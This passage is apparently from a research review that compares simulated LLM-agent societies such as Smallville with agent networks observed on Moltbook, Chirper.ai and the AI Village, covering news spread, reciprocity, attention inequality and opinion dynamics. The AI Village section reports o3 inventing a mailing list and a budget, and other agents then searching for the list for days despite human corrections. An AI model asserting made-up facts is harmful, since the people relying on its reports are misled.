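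Park and colleagues also did not show that the news needed this memory system to spread. They compared the full design with versions that lacked reflection, planning or the whole memory stream, and 100 human judges ranked the full version's interview answers as the most believable. But every version answered as an agent that had already lived through the two days with the full design. The researchers did not rerun the town with the weaker agents, so they compared only individual answers, not the spread of news, the growth of ties or attendance at the party.

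### News on Moltbook

Researchers have had to infer how news spreads on Moltbook from public text, because no study has planted a piece of news there and then interviewed the agents. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched posts from 28 January to 20 February for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated the earliest post with a phrase as its source and later uses as adoptions. This gave them 10,323 "cascades" with almost 8.6 million adoptions.

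Matching phrases are weak evidence that news has spread. Two agents running on the same model may produce the same two-word phrase independently, and an agent that retells a story in different words leaves no match. Yee and Koh acknowledge the second problem.

Their two tests of repeated exposure also give opposite results. In one, the chance that an agent adopts a phrase rises from under 1% with no exposure to about 9% after ten exposures, and peaks at around 22 exposures. In the other, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh interpret both as diminishing returns, but under diminishing returns each exposure would still make adoption more likely, only by less than the one before.

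Much of the repetition on Moltbook is plain copying. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) classed 34.1% of messages from the site's first three and a half days as exact duplicates. Seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages, and the second most common, with 2,050 copies, advertised a Trump-themed cryptocurrency. A script could post the same advertisement two thousand times and expose many agents to it without any of them passing it on.

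The closest match to the Smallville interviews is a test by Li and colleagues, who published 45 posts on Moltbook asking for the site's notable users or posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those drew answers with any references, and only one drew valid references. The 30 posts without comments show little, because only agents that find a question in their feed can answer it, whereas every agent in Smallville had to answer. The 15 posts with comments suggest that agents have little shared knowledge of their site, although naming notable users or posts is harder than saying whether there is a party.

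Li and colleagues' evidence that conversations hardly change what agents write is also relevant to how news spreads. After an agent commented on a post, its writing moved no closer in meaning to that post than to random posts from the same day. But this test would miss an agent that mentioned a piece of news once and then returned to its usual topics.

News from outside reaches Moltbook. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 15 days in April and May, when agents posted about court rulings, security breaches and new benchmark results. Such posts drew 27% to 60% more comments than others. Whether the commenting agents then carried the news elsewhere is unknown. Cha and Kim planned to trace distinctive phrases from one submolt to another, but did not do so.

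Agents on Moltbook may not need to remember news and pass it to one another. According to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), an agent reads Moltbook's content as if for the first time at every heartbeat, and the shared feed serves as a kind of external memory. Many agents can write about the same subject within an hour because the same posts are in their prompts, and stop when those posts leave the feed. In Smallville, news spread only if an agent's software retrieved it and the model brought it up in conversation.

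Information did pass into agents' stored memories in the AI Village, which the website AI Digest runs. Each agent has its own memory, a computer and internet access, and they share a group chat that people can join. In 2025, four agents were planning an event when OpenAI's o3 mentioned a 93-person mailing list that had never existed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file for it, and soon all four agents were looking for the contacts.

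The agents searched for four days, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, although people in the chat kept telling them that there was no list. The false belief may have lasted longer. A machine-written timeline, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, already mentions the list on day 63 of the project and quotes a staff member still correcting the agents on day 73. Park and colleagues' check in Smallville would not have exposed this error, because they looked for a conversation behind each claim, and in this case there had been one.

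Smallville's prediction about how news spreads is *untested* on Moltbook. In Smallville, a single item passed by word of mouth between agents that all had the same kind of lasting memory, and researchers have not been able to follow anything equivalent on Moltbook. A looser claim, that agents copy one another's text and comment on current events, does hold there. But anyone who knew Reddit would have expected that, so it is little evidence that Smallville predicted how Moltbook's agents would behave.

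### Threads without conversation

Ties on Moltbook would normally begin with a conversation, but few threads contain one. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 519,297 posts with at least one comment. In 85.6% of these threads, no comment received a reply, and only about 0.5% reached a third level of replies. In 91.4% of threads, the post's author never commented, compared with 60% to 70% on Reddit.

The threads were probably somewhat deeper than measured, because the crawler missed some nested comments. The Passau group downloaded 7,243 heavily discussed posts again at full depth, but these make up only about 1.4% of the threads. A thread with a single comment is also flat by definition, so its shape reflects how little attention the post received more than how agents converse.

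Holtz found a similar pattern in a separate crawl of the launch period. 93.5% of comments received no reply, and the average comment depth was 1.07, where 1 is a direct reply to the post. The deepest thread had five levels, while popular Reddit discussions commonly reach ten or more.

In the Passau data, 59.6% of posts had no comments. Among the rest, the median wait for the first comment was 55 seconds, and a tenth received one within six seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the first commenters are automated responders that do not read the post.

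The speed alone does not prove this. A language model can read a post and answer it within seconds, and only one of many agents has to visit for the post to get its first comment. If 22 agents each visited every 30 minutes, at times unrelated to one another, and each commented on a given post at its next visit, the median wait for the first comment would be about 55 seconds. Moltbook had thousands of active agents, so ordinary heartbeats could produce fast first comments without special scripts.

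The wording of comments is better evidence of inattention, though the figures are uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a 3.2% overlap in vocabulary between direct comments and the post, but give 0.69% elsewhere in the paper. Their measure divides the number of different words found in both texts by the number found in either, so a short comment on a long post scores low even when it is relevant. A comment of 20 different words, all taken from a post with 100, would score only 20%. Both reported values are far lower, which suggests that many comments would have fitted almost any post.

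### How often agents reply to each other

Zerhoudi and colleagues based their reciprocity figure on 1,151,825 directed links, each meaning that one agent had replied to another at least once. The agents in 18,855 pairs had replied to each other. Each of these pairs accounts for two links, so 37,710 links, or 3.3% of the total, were reciprocated.

Holtz used the same definition but found 19.7%. His network had 70,145 directed links between 63,246 pairs of agents, which implies 6,899 mutual pairs.

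| | Holtz | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 27 – 31 Jan | 27 Jan – 9 Mar |
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Median wait for first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Directed links | 70,145 | 1,151,825 |
| Mutual pairs | 6,899 | 18,855 |
| Reciprocity | 19.7% | 3.3% |

The later crawl has sixteen times as many links but fewer than three times as many mutual pairs, even though agents had more time to reply. Part of this drop in the share of links returned may be real, since most agents fell silent within weeks and an agent that has stopped running cannot reply. Accounts that commented on thousands of posts also created many links that nobody returned.

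Another part of the difference may come from the crawl. The Passau crawler sometimes missed nested comments, which include authors' answers to comments on their own posts, so its 3.3% is probably too low. Even Holtz's figure is below the baselines from Twitter (22%) and Reddit (30% to 60%).

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, from August 2026, found similar results over a longer period. It compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. It sorted groups of three users by who had commented on whom. It was clearly more common on Moltbook for one agent to comment on two others who didn't respond to it or interact with each other. Groups in which at least two users commented on each other were more common on Reddit.

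The comparison gives no overall reciprocity figure, but its user counts offer a partial explanation for the 3.3%. An account that never comments cannot return a reply, and of the 183,565 Moltbook accounts that had posted or commented, only 45,507 (about 25%) had ever commented, compared with 41% on early Reddit.

Agents can be widely connected even when reciprocity is low. Over 97% of the agents in Holtz's network were connected through chains of replies. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a similar result by Williams and Ferdinand, who found that nearly all active agents became connected within a day, but with far lower reciprocity than on Reddit or Bluesky. A few agents that comment widely can connect a whole network without any two-sided conversations.

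### Knowing of an agent and replying to it

Smallville's 0.74 is a density and Moltbook's 3.3% is a reciprocity rate, so the two can't be compared directly. Density is the share of all possible pairs that have a tie. Reciprocity is the share of pairs with some contact in which the contact went both ways. If only two agents in a town ever met, and both spoke, reciprocity would be perfect even though density was almost zero.

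The ties also differ. An agent in Smallville could know of another without ever having spoken to it, for example by hearing about Sam's candidacy from Tom. When two agents did talk, both remembered the conversation, so acquaintance was nearly always mutual. Park and colleagues mention 453 answers about awareness of other agents. These are probably only the positive answers, because 25 agents answering about 24 others would give 600 in total. If so, the 222 mutual pairs account for 444 of the 453.

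A reply on Moltbook becomes a mutual tie only if the other agent is running, comes across the reply and writes back. Reading another agent's posts, even many times, leaves no trace in the reply network, although in Smallville it would count as knowing of that agent.

Density is also a poor way to compare networks of very different sizes. Holtz's network had a density of 0.002, but to reach Smallville's 0.74, its 5,981 agents would have needed an average of more than 4,400 contacts each in three and a half days. The number of contacts per agent is a fairer comparison. The average agent in Holtz's data had replied to or received a reply from about 21 others, close to the average of 18 acquaintances in Smallville. Contacts on Moltbook were very unevenly distributed, though, and the median agent had replied to only one other agent.

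The other fair comparison is whether agents stay in contact. In Smallville, Sam's agent met Latoya's in the park, learned about a photography project and asked about it when they met again, but there is no count of how often this kind of follow-up happened. In the Passau data from Moltbook, only 3.3% of links had replies in both directions, which a conversation there requires, so at most that share could belong to a similar exchange.

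The verdict on ties is *missed* because reciprocity was low. *Contradicted* would be too harsh, since Smallville never measured replies on a feed and its agents lived in a town small enough that they kept running into each other.

### From Smallville's party to a San Francisco park

Moltbook has no cafe where agents can gather, and its agents wake on separate timers. The nearest equivalent to organizing an event is working together on a problem. Yee and Koh looked for this in 60,045 technical threads and found 164 that lasted at least half an hour and had at least three agents and five comments. Only 11 of these (6.7%) passed their quality test, and the 164 threads scored, on average, well below comparable threads with a single agent.

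That result is less damning than it looks, because the test gives most of its points for program code, so a useful discussion that produces no code will fail. Yee and Koh also note that agents may have gathered around harder problems. The data do show that sustained group work was rare, occurring in about one in 370 technical threads.

The AI Village provides a much closer match to Isabella's party. In May 2025, its agents chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. They had first proposed only the story, but AI Digest's staff suggested that this was too modest. Four agents at a time worked on the goal for about two hours a day. The event took place in San Francisco's Dolores Park on 18 June.

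AI Digest's recap gives the attendance as 23, and its timeline gives about 25. Schiavo, who hosted the event, writes of "20-odd people" and later of about 25 in her account, *Primary Hope*. The exact count of 23 is the best figure available, and it is less than a quarter of the agents' target. Schiavo adds that the audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. Some may therefore have come because of her rather than the agents' publicity.

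The agents did much of the work. They wrote an interactive story called "Resonance", made the slides, a website and a sign-up form, and promoted the event on Twitter. One of their tweets led Schiavo to volunteer. During the reading, one branch of the story made no sense, so the agents edited the slides while the audience waited.

People stepped in at several points where the project might otherwise have failed:

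- **Venue.** In nearly four weeks, the agents sent only eight emails to venues, while relying on a budget that o3 had invented. One venue quoted $7,500. The staff eventually told them to stop searching and pick a park.
- **Sign-ups.** The agents kept sharing broken links to their form, until visitors in the chat taught them to paste the address instead of retyping it.
- **The evening itself.** AI Digest supplied someone to stream the event. Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud, counted the audience's votes and told the agents about the faulty branch.

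The agents also tried to order pizza for Schiavo but had no credit card. Pizza arrived anyway, because a running group nearby happened to have some left over.

A second event a year later relied even more on human help. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, which includes a machine-written summary, describes a showcase on 13 June 2026 with newer models. Schiavo, now assigned to help from the start, proposed two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one the agents chose and did the shopping. The agents produced schedules, printed materials and working web games, and one of them caught a mistake in the venue's address. During the event, they struggled to keep up with the live audience. Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its opening cue, and Schiavo had to call on another agent twice. Fifteen people came, although more than 70 had signed up.

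Smallville had none of these practical obstacles. When an agent there wrote that it was decorating the cafe, the software treated the cafe as being decorated. Nobody had to rent the room, the invitation could not contain a broken link, and the guests were agents whose schedules came from the same software as the host's. The main difficulty was getting several agents to remember the plan for two days. The AI Village agents managed something similar for a month, though they also kept treating a nonexistent mailing list as real. Most of their failures came from practical tasks that Smallville left out.

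The verdict on events is *untested* for agent-only networks, because neither Chirper.ai nor Moltbook has a shared place where agents can attend something together. The AI Village supports a weaker version of Smallville's result, namely that several agents can carry a plan through to an actual gathering if people find ways around obstacles and do the physical work. Everyone who came to the park was human, so the gathering doesn't show whether agents would attend one another's events.

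## Unequal attention and the shape of the network

Smallville had 25 agents, so no agent there could have more than 24 acquaintances. In a network of thousands, a few members can hold hundreds of links while most hold one or two. Two simulations, first published in December 2023 and February 2024, tested whether language models produce this kind of inequality when they choose whom to link to. Attention was very unequal on both Chirper.ai and Moltbook, as it is on human platforms.

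### Growing a network one member at a time

The 2023 simulation by De Marzo and colleagues adapted the Barabási–Albert model, a standard account of how networks grow, in which a formula picks the members that each newcomer links to. In the simulation, GPT-3.5-turbo picked them instead, from a list that showed only the members' random three-character names and link counts. The software shuffled the list for each newcomer so that a member's position could not affect the choice.

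Preferential attachment means that members who already have many links attract more of the new ones. Its strength depends on an exponent, μ:

π(k) ∝ k^μ

Here *k* is a member's current number of links and π(k) is the chance that a newcomer picks that member. For example, a newcomer making one link might choose among three members who have 1, 2 and 7 links. Each member's chance is its number of links raised to the power μ, divided by the sum of those powers for all three.

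| μ | Member with 1 link | Member with 2 links | Member with 7 links | Network that results over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | Random, without large hubs |
| 0.5 | 20% | 28% | 52% | Unequal, but with limited hubs |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 70% | Scale-free |
| 2 | 2% | 7% | 91% | Hub-and-spoke |

In a scale-free network, the share of members with *k* links follows a power law, proportional to k^−α. A smaller α means a heavier tail and therefore larger hubs. Online social networks of people usually resemble the case where μ is 1.

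In the first version of the simulation, a handful of members collected nearly all the links, a more extreme concentration than in real social networks. De Marzo and colleagues then hid the link counts. Some members still became hubs, even though newcomers saw only names and should have linked at random. GPT-3.5-turbo chose certain character strings more often, perhaps because they are more common in its training text. A member with one of these names could therefore gain more links than members who had joined much earlier.

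To remove this bias, the researchers reassigned the names among the members before each choice, while keeping track of who had which links. The network was now random when the counts were hidden. With the counts visible, older members tended to have more links, and the distribution followed a power law with α = 1.93 ± 0.12, close to the value for Twitter. A member's chance of gaining a link rose roughly in proportion to the number of links it already had, as expected when μ is 1.

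These last two results are less consistent than they seem. The textbook model with μ = 1 gives an α of 3, so a value near 2 implies larger hubs than proportional choice alone would produce. The network was also small, and De Marzo and colleagues call for further analysis.

The experiment does show that GPT-3.5-turbo favors popular members when a prompt lists a popularity count beside every name and gives no other information to choose by. On real sites such as Chirper.ai and Moltbook, an agent instead sees a short selection of posts and can read their content.

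### Shared contacts and shared traits

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, gave their agents more information. In their test of preferential attachment, the network grew to 200 members, and each newcomer saw who was linked to whom. Every model favored well-connected members. GPT-3.5 did so only moderately, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most connected member so often that their networks looked like stars.

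The star result could have been a better prediction than the human-forum baseline, because it suggests that networks of newer models will be more centralized than networks of people. But it may have come too late to count as foresight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, so at least that part of the comparison was added in a later revision of the paper, possibly after the December 2024 cutoff.

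People often befriend the friends of their friends, which closes triangles in a network. Papachristou and Yuan tested whether agents do the same in a network of 50 members, split into two equal groups. At the start, two members had a 50% chance of being linked if they were in the same group and a 10% chance if they were not. Each agent then saw how many contacts it shared with each member it was not yet linked to, and chose a new link. Well over half of the new links were within a group. If the agents had chosen at random, only about 35% would have been, since a typical member had 12 unlinked members in its own group and 22 or 23 in the other.

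To test homophily, the tendency of similar members to link, an experiment gave each of 50 agents a random hobby, favorite color and location, and let each form up to five links. Agents preferred others who shared their traits. A shared favorite color mattered about as much as a shared hobby, while a shared lucky number mattered much less.

The researchers also had models choose links on behalf of members of real networks. In three American college networks from Facebook, the models picked from 15 candidates each time, and similarity usually had the largest effect. With Llama 3 on the Caltech network, the coefficient for similarity was 2.43, against 0.28 for popularity. In a company network, the preference for similarity reversed for every model, because agents acting for ordinary employees preferred to link to managers. The models adjusted to the kind of network in the prompt, so a preference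 measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

### The first field test, on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023 and soon had more than 45,000 accounts, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). Owners could only watch after writing a persona. The agents ran mostly on GPT-3.5 at first. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they later ran on a pool of models. This makes Chirper.ai easier to interpret than Moltbook, where owners run their own software.

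*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the site activated an agent. The model received the agent's biography and relevant memories of its past posts and actions. It could write a post or choose an action, such as searching the site or listing recent posts by accounts it followed. The site then showed the agent 20 posts drawn at random from a pool with up to ten posts from each of five sources: the agent's search results, posts that mentioned it, posts by accounts it followed, popular posts and random posts. The agent picked one to three of these to react to. It could like or dislike the post, follow or unfollow its author, or mention the author in a new post.

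The feed itself favored agents that were already popular. A new agent followed nobody and nobody had mentioned it, so unless it had searched for something, its pool contained just ten popular posts and ten random ones, and it saw all 20. A model that picked authors from this feed at random would still have given about half of its follows to agents with popular posts.

He and colleagues looked for homophily in the site's first 28 days, when 33,299 agents followed, liked, disliked or mentioned one another 312,969 times. Their algorithm, which finds densely connected groups without any information about language, found no separate groups after a week. After four weeks it found three, which largely matched the languages the agents posted in. The association was 0.78 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

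He and colleagues suggest that the models inferred from their characters that they should engage with similar characters. But the search function could produce much of the same separation. An agent that searches in Japanese finds Japanese posts, follows their authors and then sees more of their posts, even if it has no preference for Japanese-speaking agents.

Grouping by subject was much weaker. Among the 17,746 agents that mostly used English, an agent's posts were slightly closer in meaning to those of its own group than to the average English-speaking agent's, by about a third of a standard deviation. By the fourth week, the correlation between how often two agents engaged with each other and how far apart their posts were in meaning was only −0.013, which accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation. It was still statistically significant, but with 157 million possible pairs almost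 any correlation would be. The paper's first author co-founded a company that simulates consumers with groups of chatbots, according to the paper's disclosure.

A later analysis, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), approached homophily differently, by comparing each agent's posts with those of its own community and those of 100 random outsiders. It also raised the possibility that agents had become alike after they followed one another, in which case the links would have caused the similarity rather than resulted from it.

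*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison between Chirper.ai and a human network. It compares the posting behavior, abusive content and network structure of more than 65,000 agents, who wrote 7.7 million posts, and more than 117,000 Mastodon users, who wrote 16 million. The two groups posted similar amounts, about 118 posts per agent and 137 per Mastodon user. Their network structures are hard to compare, however, because Mastodon's main timeline is chronological, while Chirper.ai mixed popular posts into every feed. A difference in how links are distributed could come from the feeds as easily as from differences between agents and people.

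*Gender Dynamics* describes the distribution of links on Chirper.ai as scale-free, like that in the 2023 simulation. Both main patterns from the simulations, large hubs and homophily, therefore appeared on the site. But the simulations were not forecasts, because the data from He and colleagues date from spring 2023, before either simulation was public. Moltbook is the fairer test because it opened two years after the simulations.

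### Prolific agents on Moltbook

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison between Moltbook and Reddit. It covers five subjects that have a community on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and "offmychest", which is for venting. It uses every available post and comment from 27 January to 9 February 2026.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
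|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | 73,899 | 189,838 |
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Gini coefficient of texts per author | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Share of texts by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Texts by the most prolific author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Authors with only one text | about 42% | about 63% |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |

The top 1% on Moltbook is about 50 agents. Together they wrote some 35,000 texts in two weeks, or roughly 50 a day each. Few people could keep that up, but an agent easily can. An agent with a half-hourly heartbeat visits the site 48 times a day, so it can nearly match that rate by writing one text per visit. Much of the inequality may simply reflect which agents stayed switched on. The most prolific agent, with about 300 texts a day, is harder to explain this way and was more likely a script.

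The contrast with Reddit is also partly due to the platforms' ages and sizes. Moltbook was days old and Reddit two decades old, and the five communities were a much larger part of Moltbook than of Reddit. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Gini coefficients also varied among Reddit's communities. The technology community had a coefficient of 0.46, while the consciousness community had 0.70, not far below the range of 0.77 to 0.82 for the five on Moltbook.

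The last row of the table counts against strong homophily on Moltbook, since a third of the agents moved between subjects that had almost entirely separate authors on Reddit. Some of this difference is due to the small number of agents. When Goyal and colleagues sampled only as many Reddit authors as Moltbook had agents, about 2.4% of the most active authors posted in several communities, still far below Moltbook's 33.8%.

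### From writing to being noticed

Neither simulation modeled how much agents write. They modeled which members attract links, and the nearest equivalents on Moltbook are upvotes, comments and subscriptions.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured writing and attention for 15,083 accounts in the site's first twelve days. Among agents that had posted, posting was only moderately unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.601. The coefficient for upvotes received was 0.992, and the top 1% of accounts had 97% of the total. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a similar result from another study, in which a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

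These upvote figures are doubtful. One post in Price and colleagues' data had 886,840 upvotes, 59 times the number of accounts that had written anything. Either huge numbers of accounts that had never written anything voted for it, or someone inflated the count, which would have been easy while the site's database was open. Without the top 1% of accounts, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.786, which is still high but is a more believable estimate of how unequally ordinary agents received votes.

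Reply counts are harder to inflate unnoticed, because each reply has a text and an author. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, built a network from the comments available on 2 February, with 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links. They compared it with published figures for human networks and found Moltbook at or near the extreme on most measures. Its well-connected agents mostly dealt with poorly connected ones, whereas well-connected people tend to know one another. They also report extreme inequality of attention, since a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. The top tenth would hold about 46% of the links in a power-law network with an α of 2.5, an ordinary value for human networks, so that share is not remarkable in itself.

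Hou and Ji's evidence on triangles is mixed. Relative to the opportunities for them, triangles were more common on Moltbook than in nearly all the human networks. They were also more common than in random versions of Moltbook's network, where each agent kept its number of links but got new partners. This fits Papachristou and Yuan's simulation. But when Hou and Ji counted groups of three agents directly, they found fewer triangles than in the random versions.

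The two results are unlikely to both be true of the same network. Swapping partners barely changes the number of chances to form a triangle, so if a larger share of those chances become triangles, there should be more triangles. The direct count used a random sample of 5,000 agents, and a sample that misses a few hubs loses many of the triangles around them, so the result for the full network is more trustworthy. It doesn't show that agents seek out the contacts of their contacts, though, because agents that comment on one another's posts in the same busy feed will also form triangles.

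### Thinner tails than on Reddit

The longest-running evidence comes from the eight-month Moltbook study by De Marzo and colleagues. In that study, α was 2.22 for comments per post (1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit) and 2.40 for subscribers per submolt (1.86 on Reddit).

In both cases Moltbook has the thinner tail. Among posts with at least 100 comments, Moltbook posts become about 17 times rarer with each tenfold increase in comments. With an exponent of 1.8, in the middle of Reddit's range, they would become only about six times rarer. Subscriptions are the closest thing in these data to choosing a link from a list, and agents' subscriptions were also less concentrated than people's.

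Both comparisons make Moltbook look somewhat more equal than it is. De Marzo and colleagues' spam filter removed some of the site's longest threads, and their subscription figures leave out the five featured submolts. The exponents are also only rough summaries. A pure power law fitted the comments during the launch, but a curve that bends down at the far end fits the full eight months better.

Even so, the star-shaped networks in Papachristou and Yuan's simulation poorly predicted these choices. Agents on Moltbook were much more unequal than people in how much they wrote, and perhaps in the votes they received, but comments and subscriptions were less concentrated than on Reddit.

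### Upvotes that lag behind comments

De Marzo and colleagues also found a difference from Reddit that neither simulation had suggested. On Moltbook, a post with ten times as many comments has on average only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Average upvotes on Moltbook grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, while the power on Reddit is about 1.

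The researchers tested four explanations for why upvotes lagged behind comments. Downvotes were only 0.31% of all votes, so a higher rate of them in large discussions is unlikely to explain the lag. Timing is also unlikely to explain it, because after one day posts already had 99.4% of their three-day upvotes and 98.3% of their three-day comments. Upvotes lagged slightly more in threads where agents mostly agreed, which is evidence against the idea that arguments brought in comments without approval.

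The fourth explanation was that agents vote for well-known authors, whatever the size of the discussion. An author's karma predicted upvotes better than the number of comments did, with a rank correlation of 0.48 against 0.32. Some of karma's correlation is built in, since karma is a tally of approval. But when De Marzo and colleagues compared only authors with similar karma or similar numbers of followers, the exponent stayed below 1 in every group.

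They leave the cause open. Repeated commenting, which their four tests didn't cover, is one possible cause. An agent can comment on a post many times but would normally upvote it only once, so upvotes will lag behind comments if repeat comments make up a larger share of bigger threads. The spam filter would have caught only extreme cases. Comparing upvotes with the number of distinct commenters, rather than the number of comments, would test this explanation.

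The verdict on this pattern is *missed*. It is also one of the few patterns on Moltbook that someone who knew only Reddit would have predicted incorrectly.

### Concentrated totals and changing leaders

Li and colleagues found no stable elite on Moltbook, even though attention there is so unequal. For each day, they drew a network of who had commented on whom and calculated every agent's PageRank, a score that is high when many agents comment on an agent's posts, especially agents with high scores themselves. The ten highest-ranked agents held a large share of the total PageRank in the first few days, but a much smaller share after that. The agents at the top also changed from day to day.

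Total attention can still be highly concentrated. Suppose a site has 10,000 agents, and each day a different ten of them receive half of all comments. After ten days, 100 agents, or 1% of the population, will have received about half of all comments, although none of them led for more than a day.

The studies also count different things. Goyal and colleagues counted texts written, but an agent can write thousands of comments without attracting any. In Price and colleagues' data, none of the 20 agents that ranked highest for commenting on others were among the 20 that ranked highest for attracting comments. How concentrated attention appears also depends on the size of the top group measured. The highest PageRank in those data, held by an agent called eudaemon_0, was just 0.57% of the total, though this was 80 times an equal share among the 14,067 agents.

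Li and colleagues' finding that Moltbook never had more than a few dominant agents at a time is weaker than it looks. They ranked the agents each day, found the largest gap between two adjacent agents, and called every agent above it a "supernode". In a heavy-tailed ranking, the largest gap is almost always near the top, so this method finds only a few supernodes in nearly any network. Small changes in the scores can also move the gap and change which agents count as supernodes.

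Some of the turnover has little to do with how agents treat one another. Moltbook's key reset happened during the period Li and colleagues' data cover, and an agent whose owner never reconnected it can't stay at the top for long.

The 2023 network-growth simulation could not have produced this turnover, because its members never left and its links never expired, so early hubs kept their lead. The verdict is again *missed*, but this time the human-forum baseline does better. Li and colleagues contrast Moltbook with human networks in which influential people stay influential. That describes Twitter well, but on Reddit readers mostly follow subjects rather than authors, and the front page features different authors every day.

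### Popular posts or visible posts

Preferential attachment on Moltbook would mean that agents favor posts and authors because others already do. Price and colleagues found a pattern that fits this when they divided agents into four equal groups by date of first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent and the latest 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. Older members also had more links in the 2023 simulation.

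But early agents had more time to collect votes, and Price and colleagues did not correct for this. They add that early agents may have faced less competition, had more skilled owners or benefited from promotion by the site. They therefore claim only that the pattern is consistent with preferential attachment.

A feed can create the same inequality even if agents ignore popularity. The clearest evidence comes from *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026), which studied agents that left notes for one another on a public wiki. The wiki listed its latest edits, so the researchers could reconstruct which pages an agent could see when it chose where to write. When a page filled a fifth of the last 100 lines in this list, agents chose it about a fifth of the time.

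Pages with many recent edits usually had many past contributors too, but the researchers could separate the two effects. Among pages with similar numbers of contributors, a page with ten lines in the list was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, having a few earlier contributors roughly doubled a page's chances, but additional contributors made no further difference, even when there were fifty.

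They then simulated agents that either opened a new page or picked a line at random from the last 100. These agents had no preference for popular pages, yet a few pages attracted many contributors. At least 40 agents contributed to 0.5% of pages in the simulation, compared with 0.7% on the real wiki. Each edit puts a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent is more likely to see it.

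Moltbook probably works in a similar way. Its agents read a feed at each visit, and most posts stop receiving comments within hours. This also helps to explain why the leading agents changed, since an agent loses its audience when its posts drop out of view. If agents were drawn to accumulated popularity, the early leaders should have stayed ahead.

However, Moltbook's feed can also rank posts by score, so popularity can still affect which posts get attention. Posts with many votes appear higher, where more agents see them and vote for them, even if no agent pays attention to the score. The public data include comments and vote totals but not what each agent saw, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of the site's ranking from that of the agents' preferences. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some agents a randomly ordered feed with visible scores and others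 a ranked feed with hidden scores.

The simulations *anticipated* the heavy tails on Moltbook, but these were easy to guess from Reddit. The simulations deserve even less credit because the mechanism they simulated may not be the one at work on the site. The same is true of triangles. The case that they foresaw homophily is weaker, since the good evidence for homophily comes from Chirper.ai, and agents on Moltbook moved between subjects much more freely than people do.

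The simulation's name bias is a reason not to read too much into such matches. On Moltbook, names are permanent and scores are visible, so its closest counterpart among the 2023 experiments is the one with fixed names and visible link counts. In that experiment, a handful of members ended up with nearly all the links, which did not happen on Moltbook. Moltbook's agents run on many different models, which may not favor the same names, and they choose among posts they can read.

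## Agreement, imitation and conflict

A post can attract thousands of comments without changing what any other agent writes afterward. In several simulations, agents did influence one another: they moved toward agreement, hardened their views, followed one another's votes or settled on a common name for something. The most careful test on Moltbook found almost no such influence, although another study of the same site reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Open disagreement is also rare on Moltbook, and Smallville's designers had noticed that their own agents were too agreeable.

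### Ten agents and claims with a known answer

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents, each with a persona and a starting opinion about a claim. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about the claim, and another read it and stated its own view. A separate language model rated that view from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Each agent's prompt included its earlier tweets and reactions, so one exchange could affect the next.

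All 15 topics were questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is real. Each came in two versions, one with a true claim and one with a false one. Two agents started at each of the five opinion values, which gave an average opinion of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1.49. In some runs, the prompt also told agents to favor information that supported their existing beliefs, or to believe only such information.

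| Claim | Instructed confirmation bias | Final average opinion | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the added bias, opinions moved toward the truth and toward one another, but this doesn't show that the agents persuaded each other. In a control condition, agents with the same personas gave their opinion ten times without interacting, and their answers also tended toward the truth. In another run, all ten agents started out strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, and their average still fell from +2 to −1.3. No agent held the opposite view at the start, so the correction came from GPT-3.5 itself.

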